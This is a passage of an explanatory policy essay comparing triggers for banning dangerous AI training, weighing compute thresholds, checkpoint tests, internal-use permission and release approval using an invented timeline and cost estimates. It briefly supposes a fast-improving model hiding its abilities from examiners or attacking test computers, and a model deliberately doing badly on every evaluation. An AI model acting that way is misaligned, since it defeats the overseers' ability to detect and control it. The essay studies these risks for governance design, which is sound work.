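People can also get more from a finished model by running it for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could derail the use of training compute to govern AI. If a model trained within the limit could match a much larger one by thinking for longer, the limit would no longer indicate what it could do. MIRI's treaty has no general limit on how long people run permitted models, because its drafters think such controls would be much more invasive.

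Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this worry against published results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70 percent on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, 14 times as many as the 111,300 needed by models trained with about 10²⁵. The paper's overall estimate is higher: training with a tenth of the compute requires about 25 times as much compute when the model runs. Scores also stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied. At the estimated rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 16,000 times as much running compute to match one trained with 10²⁷, and the gains would probably flatten out long before that.

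This is fairly good evidence that running a model for longer does not yet defeat a limit on training. The author did the work in a MIRI fellowship with one of the treaty's drafters as mentor, but not all of the results favor the treaty. Over time, models have generally been able to use more tokens before their scores level off. The cost of reaching a given score on one index has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, though that estimate is uncertain.

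Running models efficiently matters more if developers train new models on the output. A model could spend a long time producing excellent answers, and its developer could then train a new model of similar size to give those answers quickly. The new model could think for longer and produce still better answers, which could be used to train the next one. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for this loop exist but could not tell from the data whether laboratories were using it. If the loop works, a developer could keep each training run small and still build a sequence of stronger models. The clause above would count the computation spent on generating the answers, but only an inspector with access to the developer's records could check the total.

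### Stopping harmless runs

In mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, none of them close to superintelligence, which gives a rough idea of how many harmless runs a limit on compute would stop. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful abilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and ending America's technological lead.

They try to limit the damage by letting people go on using existing models and by allowing the technical body to permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. These exceptions would bring back some of the judgments that a count of operations was supposed to avoid, such as whether a model trained on medical research is a medical tool or a general-purpose model labeled as one.

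A drafter who wanted fewer mistakes could raise the limit for a ban and require approval for a wider range of runs. With a ban above 10²⁶ FLOP and approval required from 10²² FLOP up to that limit, most of those harmless models could have gone ahead under supervision. But the regulator would then have to rely on tests during the run to detect danger, despite their weaknesses.

### ControlAI's case against limiting data centers

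Some supporters of a ban think that limiting hardware is the wrong approach. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour explain why ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, opposes a ban on building data centers in the United States. They argue that companies would put the money into better algorithms, use their existing data centers or build new ones abroad. They cite an estimate that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. They add that Chinese companies would remain free to build superintelligence.

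Leahy and Alfour think any country should ban superintelligence, even if it acts alone, because a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. The precursors of superintelligence, which for them include chips, today's models and research techniques, have military and economic uses, so a country that restricted them while others did not would weaken itself. Leahy and Alfour therefore want an international agreement that prohibits superintelligence and regulates and monitors the precursors, with provisions that take effect only when enough countries have joined.

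MIRI's treaty meets most of these objections, though it was not written in answer to ControlAI. It allows data centers to stay open under inspection, restricts research on better algorithms and would apply in China as well as the United States. Scher and colleagues reject a purely American pause because they think a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. The treaty's first article prohibits superintelligence itself, as ControlAI wants. The treaty also limits compute because nobody can recognize a superintelligent system before it exists.

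The two proposals are therefore closer than the argument about data centers suggests. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, also worked on the draft treaty that *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* introduces. The main remaining difference is how they treat precursors. MIRI would prohibit some training outright, while Leahy and Alfour call for regulation and monitoring but do not give a numerical limit. Without a limit, inspectors would know to monitor large training runs but not when to stop them.

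ControlAI's condition that enough countries must join first also means that any number in the text could be out of date when the ban takes effect. Suppose governments signed a treaty in 2027 with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and enough of them had ratified it by 2029. If the compute needed to train a given model fell tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's rate, a run within the limit could by then produce a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP at signing. The treaty should therefore require the technical body to reset the limit on the day the ban takes effect.

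## Testing the four triggers on one timeline

The four triggers are easiest to compare on a single training run. This one is invented:

- Day 0: a developer starts pretraining a large new model.
- Day 90: pretraining ends and reinforcement learning begins.
- Day 125: the model gains an ability that the law bans. Nobody notices yet.
- Day 180: the developer opens the model to its whole staff.
- Day 240: the developer releases the model to customers.

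Under the checkpoint rule, the developer submits a copy of the model every 30 days, and examiners take five days to test it and decide. Suppose that they always find the ability if the copy has it. The copy from day 120 passes, because the ability does not exist yet. The copy from day 150 fails, and the ban applies on day 155. The exposure window is

exposure = max(0, A − 125),

where A is the day on which the ban first applies to the model. If that day comes before day 125, the exposure is zero.

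| Trigger | Day the ban applies (A) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| External release | 240 | 115 days |
| Internal use | 180 | 55 days |
| Checkpoints | 155 | 30 days |
| Start of training | 0 | 0 days |

The 30-day exposure for checkpoints is high partly because the ability happened to appear soon after a test. On the same schedule, the exposure could be from 5 to 35 days, averaging 20 if the ability were equally likely to appear on any day. The 55 days for internal use depend on whose use the law counts. If a few researchers began working with the model on day 130 and their use counted, the exposure would be five days. The formula also excludes any exposure after the ban applies, although a thief could still copy the weights on day 156.

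### Turning days into work

An AI company can get a lot of work out of a model in 55 days. In September 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them worked throughout, the total was

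10,000 agents × 88 hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 100 agent-years,

where an agent-year is one agent working for a year without a break. At that scale a company gets about 27 agent-years of work a day. That comes to 820 agent-years in 30 days, 1,500 in 55 days and 3,150 in 115 days. The 55-day window has room for fifteen efforts of this size, one after another. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", so a large developer could probably afford all fifteen.

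In the invented run, the company opens the model to its staff only after those 55 days, but the model could already be working during them. OpenAI began training its model on August 28, only four days before the first agents started, and kept training it while they worked. When a further-trained version became available, OpenAI moved the agents to it.

The figure of 100 agent-years is probably too high, because OpenAI moved some agents over from other problems partway through. Agent-years also measure effort and are a poor guide to results. In the same project, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, or just over half an agent-year. It might be better for an inspector to count the text that agents produce, since a developer can split one agent into several. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, and 55 days at that rate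 would produce nearly 2 trillion.

Cotra's estimate allowed for the chips that AI research needs as well as labor, and the same limit applies here. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With ten times the labor and the same chips, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. By this estimate, 1,500 agent-years would advance the company's next AI model less than they might advance mathematics, unless the company also gave the agents more chips for experiments.

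### Changing one fact at a time

If the developer never intends to release the model, the timeline has no day 240, so a ban at release never applies and the exposure lasts as long as the company keeps the model. The other three figures stay the same. Kwon and Casper (2026) found this gap in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the 2025 federal bill, in their paper *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Regulators could demand a company's code, data and weights, but they could enforce the rules only once the company released a system to outsiders. They would also need to know already which company to investigate, and a purely internal system would not alert them.

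A ban on training can fail when the developer improves a model it already has. Suppose the ban covers runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer starts with a model from before the law and gives it 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning from day 90. The ability still appears on day 125, but the training ban never applies unless the law adds the earlier training to the total. The checkpoint rule can fail for the same reason. If the law requires tests only for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, this one needs no test, and the first ban to apply is the one on internal use, on day 180.

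Suppose instead that the run is as large as before but the dangerous ability never appears. There is no exposure to measure, and a ban on training fails because it stops a useful model on day 0. The other three rules let the developer finish the model, but the checkpoint rule may delay it. Examiners test six copies by day 180, and if the developer stops training for five days each time, the run takes 30 days longer. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for that time, at $2 an hour each, wastes up to $144 million.

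A fixed compute limit would stop more harmless runs every year. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above any given threshold will grow faster and faster. The projections probably undercount models once a threshold falls far behind the frontier, because developers are less likely to document smaller models publicly.

The checkpoint rule does badly if ability rises fast between two tests. Suppose that from day 125 the model's ability doubles every five days instead of every two months. The ban still takes effect on day 155, after 30 days of exposure, but by then the model is 64 times as capable as it was on day 125, compared with 1.4 times at the slower pace. Such a model might be able to hide the ability from examiners or attack the computers used for the test. The formula counts only days, so it does not reflect any of this.

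OpenAI's summer project suggests that a monthly test might reveal little. If OpenAI had tested every 30 days from the start of training on August 28, the first test would have fallen on September 27, 22 days after the agents found the proof. But OpenAI had already noticed a "step change" in the model's performance, which was one reason it launched the effort on September 1. A drafter could therefore require an extra test whenever the developer's own measurements jump.

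A rule on internal use might also have missed the project. If the law measured use by the number of employees instead of the amount of computation, a small team running 10,000 agents would count as light use.

### Weighing the two errors

A late ban leaves people exposed, and an early one stops harmless work. To choose between a ban on training and the checkpoint rule, let p be the probability that the run will produce the banned ability, L the expected loss from 30 days of exposure if it does, and C the value of the run if it is harmless. The ban on training is the better choice if

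p × L > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose, using invented dollar amounts, that a harmless run is worth $2 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. If 30 days of exposure carry a 1 percent chance of disaster, L is $100 billion, and the ban on training is better whenever p is above about 2 percent. If they carry a 0.01 percent chance, L is $1 billion, and p has to be above 67 percent. Two drafters who agree about how likely a run is to produce the ability can therefore want different triggers if they disagree about how safely a company can hold such a model for a month. Ball's 0.01 percent and Tegmark's 90 percent don't resolve that disagreement, because they are estimates for AI as a whole.

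Some people would put no upper limit on L, since a disaster could mean extinction. They would then choose the ban on training for any p above zero, which would forbid almost every large run. To avoid that, they have to decide what probability is too small to act on, and there is no agreed figure.

Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. On this view, careful training, good safeguards and a willingness to hold back a model can make the risk "very small", so L is low in a well-run laboratory and a ban on training would mostly destroy value. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI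 research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. Nobody has held a superintelligent system in a laboratory, so both judge L without direct evidence.

They also disagree about C, because Amodei counts the danger that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks this danger is smaller than it looks. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and as models improve, more compute gives a country more AI researchers and experiments, so a few months' lead in research matters less. The argument depends on export controls continuing to work, and it is weaker if China pools its chips and American companies do not. It also supports slowing down better than stopping, because unused chips produce no research.

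In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a regulator who has to limit both errors at once. A laboratory divides its chips among research on stronger models, safety research and customers. The regulator wants to minimize the risk of catastrophe, but may take only a limited amount of service away from customers and may delay each new ability only until a deadline. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts it by 24 points, to 51 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, the same policy cuts it by 11 points, to 14 percent. Slowing research on stronger models as well improves either result by at most one point. These numbers come from Gan's assumptions, and the deadline rules out the kind of long halt that supporters of a ban want.

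### A layered rule

A drafter does not have to choose a single trigger. The law can ask for little at the start, when nobody knows what the model will do, and for more as the evidence improves:

> 1. A developer must notify the Agency 30 days before starting any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Paragraphs 2 to 4 apply to every model trained by a developer that has ever carried out such a run, whatever the model's size.
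> 2. The developer must give the Agency a copy of the model every 30 days during training, and within one day of an unexpected jump in the developer's own measurements. If the Agency finds a banned ability, the developer must stop training.
> 3. Nobody may use the model, except in a registered test, without the Agency's permission. Permission covers one version of the model and lapses after 60 days.
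> 4. Nobody outside the developer and the Agency may have access to the model until the Agency approves its release.

The Agency would have to refuse permission or approval for any model with a banned ability. In the invented run, the developer sends its notice on day −30 and has to stop on day 155. The model never reaches company-wide use or release. The exposure lasts 30 days, as it does under the checkpoint rule alone, but paragraph 3 confines the model to registered tests during that time, so the company cannot get 820 agent-years of research out of it. If the developer's own measurements jump on day 125, it has to submit a copy by day 126, and the ban applies by day 131.

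Notice gives the Agency a list of developers and a date from which to schedule tests, though it does not stop any run by itself. This avoids what Kwon and Casper call a circular problem, in which regulators can only demand information they already know to ask for. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued delayed dangerous abilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. A 30-day notice period would therefore slow a developer's progress only slightly. It also needs few examiners and could begin as soon as the law passed, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act has an 18-month delay.

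Of the four layers, tests with power to halt do the most in the invented run. They also cover the old model the developer improved with 10²⁴ FLOP, because paragraph 1 applies to every model from a covered developer. The tests cost up to $144 million in idle chips on a harmless run, and mistaken halts would cost more. The Agency could reduce both costs by keeping examiners on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants, where inspectors can see monitoring data as it comes in.

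Permission for internal use matters most when the tests during training have missed something. The Agency could look at both what the model can do and how the company plans to use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups the information developers should provide into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The paper proposes these categories for disclosure, but they would also suit an application for permission.

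Kwon and Casper point out that companies keep changing their internal models, connecting them to other systems and sometimes letting them launch training runs or edit code that other models depend on. An approval can soon be out of date, so the permission should cover only one version and list what the model may do, for example read the company's code but not start a training run. That would be a burden for a company like OpenAI, which switched versions during an effort that lasted less than four days. Under paragraph 3 it would have had to ask again and, while it waited, leave the agents idle or continue with the older version.

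The wait also slows a company's other research. Lifland forecasts that Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, but stresses how uncertain that figure is. Lifland wants a longer wait, while someone who expects large benefits from AI would see the delay as a drawback.

Approval for release is the last layer, and the developer in the invented run never reaches it. It is mainly useful for models that have no banned ability but would be dangerous once outsiders had them, for example because anyone could download the weights and train the model further. It delays customers' access somewhat. Because private models also need permission, a company gains much less by keeping a model private than it would if the rule covered only release.

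Amodei's outline includes something close to each layer except the ban itself. It would let the government block training, internal use and release. Amodei says these decisions should follow a well-defined administrative process so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but still expects disputed judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

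### What all four layers miss

The three layers of testing can fail together. Suppose the examiners' tests miss a banned ability one time in five. If the Agency tested the model at a checkpoint, before internal use and before release, and the mistakes were unrelated, all three tests would miss the ability only once in 125 times. If the Agency used the same tests each time, or the model deliberately did badly on all of them, the miss rate would stay near one in five. So each layer should draw on different evidence. The checkpoint tests can use fixed tasks, the permission for internal use can rely on logs of what the model did in trials, and outside attackers can test the version meant for release.

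A company can also do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this is a way around nearly every restriction on AI research, including a delay on internal use. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. A developer that claimed not to be using its new model would then have to account for all its chips. Lifland holds this view with medium confidence, and the reports would not help with a laboratory the auditors did not know about. The layered rule has a similar gap for small developers. A group that has never carried out a large run can download a strong model and train it further without telling anyone, unless the law also counts the model's earlier training.

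Finally, the rule does not limit research that uses models the Agency has already approved, which is also why Gould and Bostock found that a waiting period alone gained so little time. The rule could add a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to research on stronger models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think such a cap would be about as good as a delay on internal use, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research at once and the delay has longer-lasting effects. Tadepalli's analysis also supports limits on research compute, because after allowing for the growth in Anthropic's research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the company's acceleration below half, compared with METR's 80 percent.
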